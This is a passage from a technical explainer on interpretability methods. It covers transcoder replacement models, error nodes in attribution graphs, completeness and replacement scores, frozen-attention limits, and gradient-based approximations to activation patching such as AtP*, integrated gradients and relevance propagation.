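The quality of the individual reconstructions doesn't explain this pattern. On CIFAR-100, the CLT explained at least 96% of the variance at the first and last layers, but only about 86% in its weakest region. That region lies mostly or entirely within the last five layers, which the researchers could replace without losing accuracy. Accuracy fell only when they also replaced earlier layers, which were generally reconstructed better but whose errors pass through more of the network.

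The way the model classifies images also makes late errors less harmful. It processes an image as a set of patches, plus one extra token that collects information about the whole image. Only the extra token's final vector determines the class. An error in a patch can affect the class only if attention in a later layer carries it to that token, so a patch error in the last MLP has no effect. When Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced the MLP outputs for the extra token alone, accuracy stayed at or slightly above the original level, even with all 12 layers replaced. Errors would probably do more harm in a task that uses the patches directly, such as outlining objects.

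They also compared three ways of making the features sparse. On COCO, the version with the lowest average explained variance (89.3%) had the highest accuracy after full replacement, at 40.1% compared with 38.6% and 39.1% for the other two. The differences are small, but this is another case in which better reconstruction didn't bring higher accuracy after replacement.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* trained replacements for the attention and MLP in each of Leela Chess Zero's 15 layers, 30 in total. For each replacement, the average length of the error was below 30% of the average length of the true output, and the explained variance was above 60%. These are reconstruction scores, so they don't show how well the model would play with all 30 replacements running together. The paper's interventions don't need the replacements to run together, because they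 change one feature's contribution to the original model's residual stream and let the original layers compute the rest. If the replacements did run together, attention errors would also change which squares exchange information, which doesn't happen directly when only the MLPs are approximated.

### Why these figures cannot be ranked

How often a replacement model agrees with the original depends on how strongly the original prefers its top token, as well as on the size of the replacement's errors. The Qwen3 transcoders agree with the original on 98.7% of prompts and Anthropic's CLT on 50%, but this doesn't show that the transcoders are about twice as good. Suppose a replacement model adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the difference between the top two logits. If the original gives those tokens probabilities in the ratio 57:43, the noise reverses their order 39% of the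 time, so the two models agree 61% of the time. If the ratio is 98:2, the noise reverses their order only about 5 times in 100,000.

The other tests differ even more in what they replaced and measured:

| Work | Replaced | Tested on | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | All 17 MLPs | Correct predictions with under 80% confidence | Top-token agreement |
| Mao and colleagues | All 28–40 MLPs, possibly with error terms | One position in prompts for three memory tasks | Top-token agreement, KL divergence |
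| *DifFRACT* | MLPs in 16 of 57 blocks | 512 image prompts | Cosine similarity of final latents |
| Chatzoudis and colleagues | 2–12 of 12 MLPs | Images from three datasets | Classification accuracy |
| *Tracing the Thought* | 15 MLPs and 15 attention layers, scored individually | Chess positions | Error length, explained variance |

The measures have no common scale. A classifier's accuracy can stay the same while its probabilities change, and an image latent can change a lot without changing which objects appear. In FLUX, 41 unchanged blocks also ran after the replaced ones and may have corrected or amplified the errors.

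Comparing two sets of dictionaries fairly requires running both in the same model on the same tokens, without error terms, so that errors propagate through the layers. The loss increase and KL divergence on ordinary text then measure how much each set degrades the model's predictions overall. Top-token agreement is more informative when reported separately for different levels of the original model's confidence.

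## Adding each layer's error back into the trace

If a replacement model predicts a different token from the original model, tracing the replacement's computation cannot explain the original's prediction. Researchers therefore usually add each layer's error back before tracing. This stops errors from building up but doesn't explain them, and each error enters the trace as a source that cannot be traced further back.

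### Error terms in sparse autoencoder circuits

Marks and colleagues wrote each activation as the SAE's reconstruction plus its error:

$$x = \underbrace{\sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b}_{\text{reconstruction}} + \varepsilon(x)$$

Here $v_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$ and $b$ is a constant. Replacing $x$ with the right-hand side changes nothing in the model, so they could treat the features and the error terms as parts of the original model. Each error became a node in the graph, and they estimated its effect on the output as they did for features.

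They then measured how much Pythia-70M relied on these nodes when choosing between singular and plural verbs, by keeping a selected set and fixing everything else at its average value. Fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance. Removing all the error nodes on the residual stream severely disrupted the model and lowered the best performance that any circuit could reach. Removing those on the MLP and attention outputs did less damage. This makes sense because an error on the residual stream contains part of everything the earlier layers have written.

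The features were also necessary. Removing a few feature nodes eliminated the model's performance on the task, even with every error node left in place.

Marks and colleagues still had to estimate effects with gradients, because their graphs ran through the MLPs' nonlinear activation functions. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, avoided this in GPT-2 Small by replacing the MLPs with transcoders. Each feature's input is then an exact linear function of earlier features, provided the attention patterns are held fixed. They proved that any active node's value equals the sum of the contributions from all leaf nodes, the nodes without inputs.

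Their leaf nodes include the token embeddings and the dictionaries' error terms. They removed the error terms before searching for circuits, because nobody can interpret them. But the theorem also holds with the error terms included, and each activation is then exactly the sum of a part from the prompt's tokens and a part from the errors.

### Building the local replacement model

Ameisen and colleagues kept the error terms, and combined them with transcoders and fixed attention patterns in the local replacement model. It takes four steps to build one for a given prompt:

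1. Run the original model on the prompt. At every layer and token position, store the residual stream, the MLP output $y^l$, the attention patterns and the denominators that normalization divides by.
2. Feed the stored streams to the transcoders to get their reconstructions $\hat y^l$, and compute the errors $\varepsilon^l = y^l - \hat y^l$.
3. Replace each MLP with its transcoder plus $\varepsilon^l$, which is now a constant.
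4. Fix the attention patterns and normalization denominators at their stored values.

The activations match those of the original model at every layer. The first layer receives the same token embeddings as in the original model, and its attention applies the stored patterns to the same vectors, so attention's output is the same. The transcoder receives the same input as in step 2 and again outputs $\hat y^1$, and adding $\varepsilon^1$ gives $y^1$. The second layer therefore receives the original residual stream, and the same argument applies to each later layer up to the output. It also holds for a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), since all the earlier features that write to a layer have their original activations.

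In the error recursion, the deviation starts at zero and stays there because adding each layer's error back cancels it as soon as it arises. In practice, the two models can differ by rounding errors, but any larger difference means the code has a bug.

Even a transcoder that always output zero would match the MLP output exactly once its error was added back, because the error would be the entire MLP output. The dictionaries can be judged only by how much of the computation goes through their features.

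*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the match also holds only for the prompt that supplied the constants. Suppose a transcoder outputs 5 where the true output is 6, so the stored constant is 1. If it outputs 5 again on another prompt where the true output is 4, adding the constant gives 6 and doubles the error from 1 to 2.

Ameisen and colleagues compare the model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges further away. The constants give a weaker guarantee than a first-order Taylor approximation because they correct the values but not the transcoders' slopes.

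### What an edge measures

With attention patterns and denominators fixed, the only nonlinearities left are the features' own activation functions. Everything between one feature's output and another feature's input is linear, so the effect of the first on the second is exact. For per-layer transcoders (PLTs), the weight of the edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\; W_{dec,s}^{\top}\; J^{\blacktriangledown}_{s\to t}\; W_{enc,t}$$

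The source writes its activation $a_s$ times its decoder vector $W_{dec,s}$ to the residual stream. The frozen Jacobian $J^{\blacktriangledown}_{s\to t}$ maps this vector to the target's layer and token position. Its dot product with the target's encoder vector $W_{enc,t}$ then gives the source's contribution to the target's input. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses this form for Gemma-3-4b-it, which takes images as well as text. A CLT feature has a different decoder for each layer it writes to, so its edge is the sum of this expression over those layers that come before the target.

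The frozen Jacobian adds up all the routes that don't pass through an MLP. At each layer, a vector can stay on the residual stream, which leaves it unchanged, or go through an attention head, which multiplies it by a fixed matrix and by the attention weight from the stored pattern. The Jacobian leaves out routes through later MLPs because the graph represents them as separate edges through those layers' features.

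The error vector replaces $a_s W_{dec,s}$ for an error node, as the embedding does for a token. All the edges into a feature sum to its pre-activation, the value that its threshold applies to, apart from any constant bias.

A single backward pass from a feature's encoder gives all the edges into that feature, so the number of passes grows with the number of active features, which grows with the length of the prompt. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski et al., 2025) is an open-source version that works on models with up to 14 billion parameters. By default, it traces back from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if those already cover 95% of the probability.

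### A two-layer example

The smallest useful example has one token, two MLP layers, no attention and a stream with two entries. Each dictionary has one active feature. Normalization divides the stream by its root-mean-square size.

| Stage | True MLP output | Stream afterwards | Denominator | Feature writes | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | – | (1, 1) | 1 | – | – |
| Layer 1 | (0, 6) | (1, 7) | 5 | (0, 5) | (0, 1) |
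| Layer 2 | (16, 0) | (17, 7) | 13 | (12, 0) | (4, 0) |

Feature 1 has encoder (1.5, 1) and decoder (0, 2). Its activation is 2.5, so it writes (0, 5). Feature 2 has encoder (5, 5) and decoder (1.5, 0). It reads the stream (1, 7) divided by 5, which gives an activation of 8, so it writes (12, 0). The output logit is the dot product of the final stream, divided by 13, with (13, 13), which equals 24.

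The edge from feature 1 to feature 2 follows from the formula. The frozen Jacobian is division by 5, so the weight is $2.5 \times (0,2)\cdot(5,5)/5 = 5$. The other edges work the same way:

| Source | Into feature 1 | Into feature 2 | Into the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 2.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Feature 1 | – | 5 | 5 |
| Error 1 | – | 1 | 1 |
| Feature 2 | – | – | 12 |
| Error 2 | – | – | 4 |
| Sum | 2.5 | 8 | 24 |

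The sums match the activations and the logit exactly. Without the error terms, the stream would end at about (13.2, 6) instead of (17, 7).

The errors contribute more to the logit than the 5 from their direct edges. Error 1 also supplies an eighth of feature 2's input, so it accounts for an eighth of the 12 that feature 2 contributes, or another 1.5. In total, 6.5 of the 24 comes from errors, or 27%.

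### The influence matrix and the two scores

Real graphs have too many paths to add up by hand, so Ameisen and colleagues use a matrix. They take the absolute value of every edge and divide by the total going into its target, so that the inputs of each node sum to one. If $N$ is the resulting matrix, with targets as rows and sources as columns, then

$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \cdots = (I-N)^{-1} - I$$

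The strength of a path is the product of its edges in $N$, and each entry of $B$ is the total strength of all paths between two nodes. The rows of $B$ for the logits give every node's influence on the output. When a graph has several logits, each is weighted by its probability.

This is equivalent to a random walk that starts at the logit and moves backward, choosing each input with a probability equal to its share. The walk ends at a token or an error node, because these nodes have no inputs.

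The replacement score is the probability that the walk ends at a token. In the two-layer example, it is 0.73. All the edges there are positive, so this is also the share of the logit that comes from the token.

The completeness score is the average share of a node's direct inputs that doesn't come from error nodes, taken over all nodes that have inputs and weighted by each node's influence on the output. In the example, errors supply 21% of the logit's input, 12.5% of feature 2's and none of feature 1's. With respective weights of 1, 0.50 and 0.52, the completeness score is 0.87.

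A path through an error node thus adds nothing to the replacement score, but its explained steps still count toward completeness.

### How unexplained shares compound along a path

Ameisen and colleagues give these values for their 18-layer model, using dictionaries with 10 million features:

| Dictionary | Completeness | Replacement | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLT | 0.80 | 0.61 | 2.3 |
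| PLT | 0.78 | 0.37 | 3.7 |

Path length is the average number of edges between a token and the logit, weighted by path strength. CLT paths are shorter mainly because a CLT feature can write directly to many later layers.

These numbers probably describe single examples rather than averages over many prompts. They come from tables in which each row links to one example graph, while Ameisen and colleagues show their averages, computed over a dataset of 260 prompts, in plots. The graphs linked beside the scores appear to be for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", and those beside the path lengths for an analogy about capital cities. Ameisen and colleagues don't explicitly state whether the values belong to the linked graphs.

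A rough calculation shows how the columns fit together. If a share $c$ of each node's input comes from tokens and features, a backward walk of $n$ steps avoids error nodes with probability $c^n$:

$$0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60, \qquad 0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$$

These results are close to the replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37. The agreement should not be taken too seriously, because the scores and path lengths seem to come from different prompts, the unexplained share varies between nodes, and the average path length counts only paths that reach a token. But the calculation explains how the CLT and PLT can have nearly equal completeness and very different replacement scores. They leave similar shares unexplained at each step, but the PLT's paths have more steps.

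Adding the errors back stops them from building up in the activations, but the unexplained part still builds up along the trace. At a completeness of 0.80, a chain of ten steps would have an 11% chance of avoiding every error node. A replacement score of 0.9 with paths of 3.7 steps would require errors to supply no more than about 3% of each node's input, compared with 22% in the PLT example.

### What the scores can miss

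Both scores use the absolute value of each edge, which can make errors look less important than they are. Suppose a node receives +10 and −9 from two features and +1 from an error node. The error makes up 5% of the input by absolute value, but half of the net input of 2.

Having more active features can also raise the scores. Zhuo and colleagues compared four kinds of CLT on the same 100 prompts. The one with JumpReLU activations reconstructed the MLP outputs worst but had the second-highest replacement score. They attribute this score to its larger number of active features (452 per token, compared with 360 for the best one), which give the graph more paths that avoid error nodes.

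The replacement score is also easy to confuse with the accuracy of the uncorrected replacement model. Despite the score's name, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* classes it as a measure of reconstruction, along with FVU. Each edge in the graph uses activations from the original model, so the score doesn't measure how the dictionaries would behave on altered residual streams.

In 2025, when researchers from five organizations replicated and extended the method, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues fine-tuned a set of GPT-2 transcoders so that the replacement model, without error terms, would predict the same tokens as the original. KL divergence improved, falling from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score worsened slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. The graph scores are therefore better for judging how much of a corrected trace consists of features than for judging whether the dictionaries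 can work without error terms.

Most graphs that people read have been pruned. An unpruned graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues' default settings remove about 90% of the nodes and keep about one in 500 edges. To score a pruned graph, Lindsey and colleagues add each removed feature's output to the error node at the same layer and position.

On one acronym prompt, pruning the graph to 27 nodes instead of 236 lowered completeness from 0.87 to 0.58. The default setting kept 55 nodes and gave a completeness of 0.70. A completeness score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it was measured before or after pruning.

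### Where error nodes block the trace

In an attribution graph, an error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones. A researcher can see that the error at layer 9 increased a feature's activation, but not what caused that error. The error does depend on earlier computation in the real model, since both the MLP and its transcoder respond to the stream they receive, but the graph leaves out these connections.

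Error nodes are also much coarser than features, because each layer and token position has only one, which holds everything the dictionary missed there. If the dictionary missed two concepts that push a later feature in opposite directions, their effects partly cancel in the single edge from the error node to that feature.

In one severe case, Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request to write malware, with scrambled spelling and random capital letters, and it refused. Almost all the graph's nodes on the garbled tokens were error nodes. Features related to refusal were active where the model began its answer, but the researchers could not trace them back to anything in the request. They consider this unsurprising because the prompt was unlike the text on which they had trained the dictionary. But people who study attempts to get around a model's safeguards often need to trace unusual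 prompts like this one.

The problem also occurs with ordinary prompts. Lindsey and colleagues report that in many cases there are too many error nodes to trace the important circuits. A more complete graph can also be too large to interpret. For one of the verb agreement tasks, Marks and colleagues raised the threshold for including a node until 86 nodes were left, few enough to label by hand. That circuit recovered only 21% of the difference in performance between the full model and one with every node fixed at its average value.

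A graph's overall scores can look acceptable even if the errors are concentrated on the few tokens that the question is about, so it is worth checking which token positions the error nodes' influence comes from before interpreting the graph.

### What frozen attention leaves out

Freezing the attention patterns makes the edges linear, but the graph then shows only what information moved from one token to another, not why the model attended to those tokens. It leaves out any effect a feature has by changing an attention pattern, and no error node marks the gap. A graph can therefore have high scores and still miss the most important step.

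Ameisen and colleagues give a simple example. The prompt mentions a visit to Aunt Sally and ends with a second "Aunt", and Claude 3.5 Haiku completes it with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from the first "Sally" to the output, but these show only that the model copied the name. The interesting step, finding the right word to copy, happens in the attention patterns.

The graph for a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended has the same problem. It traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list of options, but not to anything that explains how the model recognized 1945 as correct.

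The omission can also make a token look unimportant. When the 18-layer model completed an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affected where the model attended.

### Tracing attention as well

The score that determines how strongly a head attends from one token to another is a product of two linear readings of the stream, one at each token. Ge and colleagues used this in 2024 to split the score into contributions from pairs of features. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the same idea to attribution graphs. If $q$ is the token that attends and $k$ is the token it attends to, then

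$$\text{score}(q,k) = \Big(\sum_i f_i v_i + b + \varepsilon\Big)_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, \Big(\sum_j f_j v_j + b + \varepsilon\Big)_k$$

where $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for each pair of features, plus terms that involve the constants and errors. With 100 active features at each token, there are 10,000 feature pairs per head. The unexplained shares multiply here too. If features supplied 80% of the reading at each token and the errors contributed in proportion, pairs of features would account for only 64% of the score.

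For the Aunt Sally prompt, Kamath and colleagues found that the relevant heads matched features for names of aunts and uncles at both tokens. To test this, they selected the 3–10% of heads that contributed most to the edges. They then weakened the aunt-and-uncle features at "Sally", but only in the calculation of those heads' attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic names for aunts.

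When the researchers froze the patterns of all the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect. They suspect that later heads otherwise compensate by attending to "Sally" themselves. A graph with frozen attention would not show this compensation.

The method explains a head's score for each pair of tokens, but the attention pattern also depends on how those scores compare with each other. A head may attend to one token mainly because the others scored low, and finding out why they scored low still takes manual work.

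Kamath and colleagues also had to identify which heads carried each edge. This is difficult with transcoders, because the number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. They considered three ways to place features at every layer, so that each edge passes through at most one head:

- Replace each attention layer with a multitoken transcoder. As an update on the Transformer Circuits Thread describes, its features are computed at one token and carried to others by a learned mixture of the layer's existing attention patterns.
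- Train SAEs on the attention outputs, and use them together with transcoders for the MLPs.
- Train SAEs on the residual stream at each layer.

They chose SAEs on the residual stream because the other two methods accumulated error in the stream across layers, and error nodes then dominated the graphs. With this choice, however, edges that pass through an MLP are no longer exactly linear, so they depend on gradients again and may hold only very close to the original activations. Some error nodes also remained. In the multiple-choice example, the method showed that heads attended to the option with "correct answer" features, but error nodes hid part of how those features arose.

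Other researchers have kept working on replacing attention itself. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, train a sparse substitute called Lorsa, which breaks attention layers into simpler units that people can interpret individually. He and colleagues combined Lorsa with transcoders in a two-layer transformer, so that features replaced both the attention and MLP layers. This gave a clear graph of how the model continues a repeated sequence, but the model was too small to show much else.

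OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, has since applied this combination to Qwen3-1.7B. Neuronpedia's *qwen3-1.7b* page dates the release of the dictionaries to April 2026. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, the graphs have separate nodes for attention and list the feature pairs that contribute most to which token each attention node selects. The attention replacements have their own reconstruction errors, so whether they improve a trace depends on how much error they add. The graphs' completeness and replacement scores would show this only if they included the attention errors.

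*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) changes the model instead of the replacement. It trains GPT-2 further so that most of its attention connections have no effect, then builds attribution graphs with CLTs. Over ten pruned graphs, accounting for 90% of the attribution took 16.1 times fewer token pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model than in the ordinary one. On a prompt asking for the opposite of "large", it took five heads instead of more than forty. With so few heads, researchers can inspect each one by hand, but the trace describes the retrained model, which may not compute its answers the same way as the original.

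## Attributing effects through stacked nonlinearities

The edges of an attribution graph are exact because freezing attention patterns and normalization denominators leaves only linear operations between two features. To find an activation's effect in the unfrozen model, where every later layer reacts, a researcher must either rerun the model for each activation or estimate the effects from gradients. Gradient estimates take little compute, but they can be wrong by a factor of hundreds.

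### The target and its first-order estimate

The rerun is called activation patching. If it sets an activation $a$ to a baseline value, the effect on an output quantity $m$ is

$$I(a) = m(x_{clean} \mid a \leftarrow a_{base}) - m(x_{clean})$$

The baseline value usually comes from a second prompt with a different correct answer, but it can also be zero or the activation's average over a dataset. The choice of baseline affects what the experiment measures. For example, if the second prompt replaces a name with a random one, the experiment shows how the model prefers the right name to a random name. This may involve different components from choosing between two names in the sentence.

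For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, each of which would need its own run. Attribution patching replaces all these runs with a first-order estimate from two forward passes and one backward pass. With $\delta = a_{base} - a_{clean}$, the true effect is

$$I(a) = \underbrace{\nabla_a m\big|_{a_{clean}}\cdot\delta}_{\text{estimate}} + \underbrace{\int_0^1 (1-t)\;\delta^{\top}\,\nabla_a^2 m\big|_{a_{clean}+t\delta}\;\delta\;dt}_{\text{remainder}}$$

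The remainder depends on the curvature of $m$ along the whole line between the two values, and for small changes it shrinks with the square of $\delta$. This form requires $m$ to be smooth, so it doesn't apply when a feature crosses its threshold.

Stacking layers adds curvature. For two functions of one variable, the second derivative of the combination is

$$(f\circ g)'' = f'(g)\,g'' + f''(g)\,(g')^2$$

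Each further layer adds a term to the remainder that multiplies the layer's curvature by the square of the combined slope of the layers before it. A late layer that is only mildly curved can therefore cause a large remainder if earlier layers amplify the change.

### Two saturated layers

The gradient estimate can miss almost all of a change, as it does for $y = \tanh(2\tanh(2x))$, because $\tanh$ is steep near zero and almost flat for large inputs. Moving $x$ from 1.5 to 0 lowers $y$ by 0.963. The slope at 1.5 is only 0.0028, so the gradient estimate is a drop of 0.0043, about 0.4% of the true change. For a single $\tanh(2x)$, the estimate would be 3% of the true change.

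In a chain like this, the shares recovered at each layer multiply. The gradient recovers 3.0% of the change in the inner tanh and 14.9% of the resulting change in the outer one, so it recovers 0.44% overall. A third layer of the same kind would reduce this to about 0.07%. Adding the second-order term at $x = 1.5$ raises the estimate only to 0.017, because the function's curvature there is also very small.

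The estimate is just as poor in the other direction. At $x = 0$ the slope is 4, so the predicted change from 0 to 1.5 is 6, more than six times the true change. So a gradient estimate can be too small or too large depending on which of the two prompts supplies the gradient.

A transformer's residual connections limit how much approximation error builds up, because a change can also pass directly along the residual stream. Only the paths through nonlinear operations introduce this error.

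### Where transformers break the estimate

Gradient estimates can be far too small when attention is saturated. If only one key changes, the softmax weight on its token is a sigmoid function of its attention score. Suppose that score exceeds the log-sum-exp of the other scores by 7, so the head puts 99.9% of its weight on the token. Patching the key removes this difference and lowers the weight to 50%. The actual fall is 49.9 percentage points, but the gradient estimate is 0.6. Kramár and colleagues found many such cases in Pythia-12B, where keys and queries with large effects received very low estimates.

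A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers that oppose its direct effect, so the two effects can nearly cancel. If the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, the total is 1. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 11% brings the estimated total close to zero, so the component appears to have almost no effect.

**Normalization.** Suppose a patch replaces the whole residual stream $h$ with a perpendicular vector $h'$ of the same length. The normalized stream changes from $h/S$ to $h'/S$. The Jacobian of RMSNorm removes the part of any change that lies along $h$, so the gradient predicts $(h+h')/S$, which adds $h'$ without removing $h$. Holding the denominator $S$ constant gives exactly the right answer here because the two vectors have the same length.

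Early activations pass through the most nonlinear operations, which is consistent with the underestimates that Marks and colleagues found in the first MLP and early residual stream. The first MLP of GPT-2 Small is also a special case because it acts as an extension of the token embedding. Patching it changes much of the information about the token's identity that later layers receive, and a linear approximation is less likely to be accurate over such a large change.

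### AtP\*: repairing two of the failures

Kramár and colleagues' method, AtP\*, corrects the attention and cancellation problems separately. For a query or key, it computes the new attention weights exactly and uses gradients only from there on. If $A$ is the vector of attention weights that belongs to a query $q$, the estimate becomes

$$\hat I(q) = (A_{patched} - A_{clean})^{\top}\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial A}\bigg|_{clean}$$

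Each key affects the attention weights of many queries, so the estimate for a key sums this expression over those queries. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes. In the example above, the change in the attention weight would be exact, and any remaining error would come from later layers.

For cancellation, AtP\* uses a procedure called GradDrop. It repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's $L$ layers, each time blocking the gradient through one layer's output, and combines the absolute values of the resulting estimates:

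$$\hat c(a) = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\big|\hat I_{l}(a)\big|$$

If the opposing effect of −9 runs through a single layer of a 24-layer model, blocking that layer gives an estimate of 10, while the other estimates stay near zero. The combined score is about 0.43. GradDrop therefore makes the component detectable again but underestimates its true effect, which is 1.

This is enough for the intended use, which is to rank components and then patch the highest-ranked ones exactly. A false alarm takes only one forward pass to rule out, but nobody will check a component that the ranking missed. On Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching found the most important components with less compute than the alternatives that Kramár and colleagues tried, and AtP\* found more of the components that attribution patching had missed. For attention components, most of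 the gain came from recomputing the softmax. GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompts, since paths that cancel on one prompt often don't on another. Kramár and colleagues didn't evaluate how close the estimates were to the true effect sizes.

AtP\* may miss components, so Kramár and colleagues provide a statistical check. They patch random subsets of the low-ranked components and compare the average effect of subsets that contain a given component with that of subsets that don't. They use these differences to calculate an upper confidence bound on the largest effect the ranking could have missed. The check works best when the effects of different components roughly add.

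### Integrated gradients and where to sample

Integrated gradients replace the slope at one end of the line with the average slope along it:

$$\hat I_{IG}(a) = \delta\cdot\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{k=1}^{Z}\nabla_a m\big|_{a_{clean}+t_k\delta}$$

With enough steps $Z$, the sum approaches an integral, and the estimate approaches the exact effect of moving $a$. Ten steps are plenty for the double tanh, but only if the sample points are well placed:

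| Slopes used for $x$ from 1.5 to 0 | Estimated drop | Share of the true 0.963 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean end only | 0.0043 | 0.4% |
| Average of the two ends | 3.00 | 312% |
| 5 midpoints | 0.944 | 98% |
| 10 midpoints | 0.963 | 100% |
| 10 points, including the clean end only | 0.664 | 69% |
| 10 points, including the baseline end only | 1.263 | 131% |

The midpoints are the centres of ten equal intervals. The formula of Marks and colleagues includes the baseline end but not the clean end, and *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) does the reverse. Both rules converge to the right value, but more slowly than the midpoint rule, which takes no extra computation.

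**Interpolating activations.** Marks and colleagues move an internal activation gradually from its original value to its patched value. When only one activation moves, the result approaches its true patching effect. Activations that don't depend on each other, such as all the features of one dictionary, can be moved together to save computation. Their scores then add up to the effect of patching the whole group, which may not equal the sum of their individual effects. Activations at different depths need separate runs, so the method takes about $Z$ forward and backward passes per layer, where $Z$ is the number of interpolation steps.

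**Interpolating inputs.** Hanna and colleagues' method, EAP-IG, scores the edges between components. It blends the token embeddings of the two prompts and runs the whole model on each blend. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, it multiplies the full change in $u$'s output $z_u$ by the average gradient at $v$'s input:

$$\hat I(u\to v) = (z_u^{base}-z_u^{clean})^{\top}\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{k=1}^{Z}\nabla_{v}\,m\big|_{\text{blend }k}$$

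All edges share the same $Z$ runs, whatever the model's depth. The shortcut introduces an error that more steps cannot remove, because an internal activation doesn't change at a constant rate as the inputs blend. In the double tanh, most of the inner value's change happens while $x$ is close to 0, where the outer slope is steep. The method weights all values of $x$ equally, so even with unlimited steps it gives the inner value an effect of 0.475, about half the true 0.963.

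Unlike plain attribution patching, EAP-IG can also use the KL divergence from the original output as its metric. Plain attribution patching takes the gradient at the clean prompt, where this divergence is at its minimum of zero, so the gradient is zero and every component would get a score of zero.

**Conductance.** To fix the uneven movement, conductance multiplies each gradient by the distance that the activation actually moved in that step:

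$$\mathrm{Cond}(a) \approx \sum_{k=1}^{Z}\nabla_a m\big|_{\text{blend }k}\cdot\big(a_{k}-a_{k-1}\big)$$

Conductance takes the same $Z$ runs and approaches 0.963 for the inner tanh. If every route from input to output passes through a set of activations exactly once, as with the residual stream at one depth and all positions, the sum of their conductances approaches the total change in the output. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, consider conductance arguably the most principled way to apply integrated gradients inside a model, but note that recent benchmarks don't use it. However, conductance measures how much of the change passes through an activation when the whole input changes, which can differ from the effect of patching that activation alone.

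### Relevance propagation

Relevance propagation changes the backward pass instead of averaging many of them. In the version that Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, adapted to patching, the estimate is $\delta\cdot\rho$, where the coefficient $\rho$ takes the place of the gradient. Special rules for the nonlinear operations determine $\rho$:

| Operation | Rule in the backward pass |
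|---|---|
| Normalization | Treat the denominator as a constant |
| GELU or SiLU, of the form $x\,\Phi(x)$ | Treat $\Phi(x)$ as a constant |
| Attention | Treat the attention weights as constants (optional) |
| Product of two branches in a gated MLP | Halve the gradient to each branch |

The computation still requires two forward passes and one backward pass. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues kept the ordinary gradient for attention in their tests, while Arora and colleagues froze the attention weights.

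Relevance propagation's rule for activation functions uses the slope of the line from the origin to the current point, rather than the curve's slope there. For the double tanh, this gives the exact drop of 0.963 when the input moves from 1.5 to 0, because the line passes through both endpoints. When the input moves from 1.5 to 1, the rule predicts a drop of 0.321, nearly 70 times the true drop of 0.005. The ordinary gradient is off by a factor of only about three. Relevance propagation is therefore best suited to estimating the effect of removing an activation entirely, and it can exaggerate the effect of a small change within a flat region.

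The half rule has a similar limitation. Suppose a value of 2 is multiplied by a gate of 3. If both go to zero, the product changes by −6. The half rule gives −6, but the ordinary gradient counts the product once for each factor and gives −12. Along a path through three gated MLPs, this double counting could inflate the effect eightfold. But if only the value goes to zero, the gradient gives the correct −6 and the half rule gives −3. The two branches of a gated MLP read the same stream, so usually both change, though not necessarily by similar amounts.

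Arora and colleagues prove that the scores add up to the model's output when the baseline is zero. Their proof covers models in which every operation is linear or a gated product once the rules are applied. It doesn't extend to differences between two prompts, because the coefficients come from the clean prompt alone and may not reproduce the model's output on the other prompt.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the estimates with exact patching on 100 pairs of prompts for indirect object identification (IOI). In this task, the model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Each cell gives the correlation with exact patching for attribution patching, then for RelP:

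| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.20, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 | 0.01, 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.91, 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 | 0.47, 0.62 |

RelP did better than attribution patching in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and site tested. A few very wrong scores for important components can ruin a correlation, so some estimates in GPT-2 Large may still have been useful despite the near-zero correlation. In both GPT-2 models shown, attribution patching was unreliable at the first MLP. The results for Qwen2-7B are more worrying for work on current models, because even RelP's estimates for its MLP outputs account for less than 40% of the variance in the true effects. Correlation also ignores scale, so estimates that were all ten times too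 large could still have a correlation of 1.

### Why a correct total does not make each score correct

Integrated gradients, conductance and relevance propagation can all guarantee what their attributions add up to, under the right conditions. This rules out some errors, such as the almost complete loss of the effect in the double tanh, but it doesn't determine how the total is divided among components.

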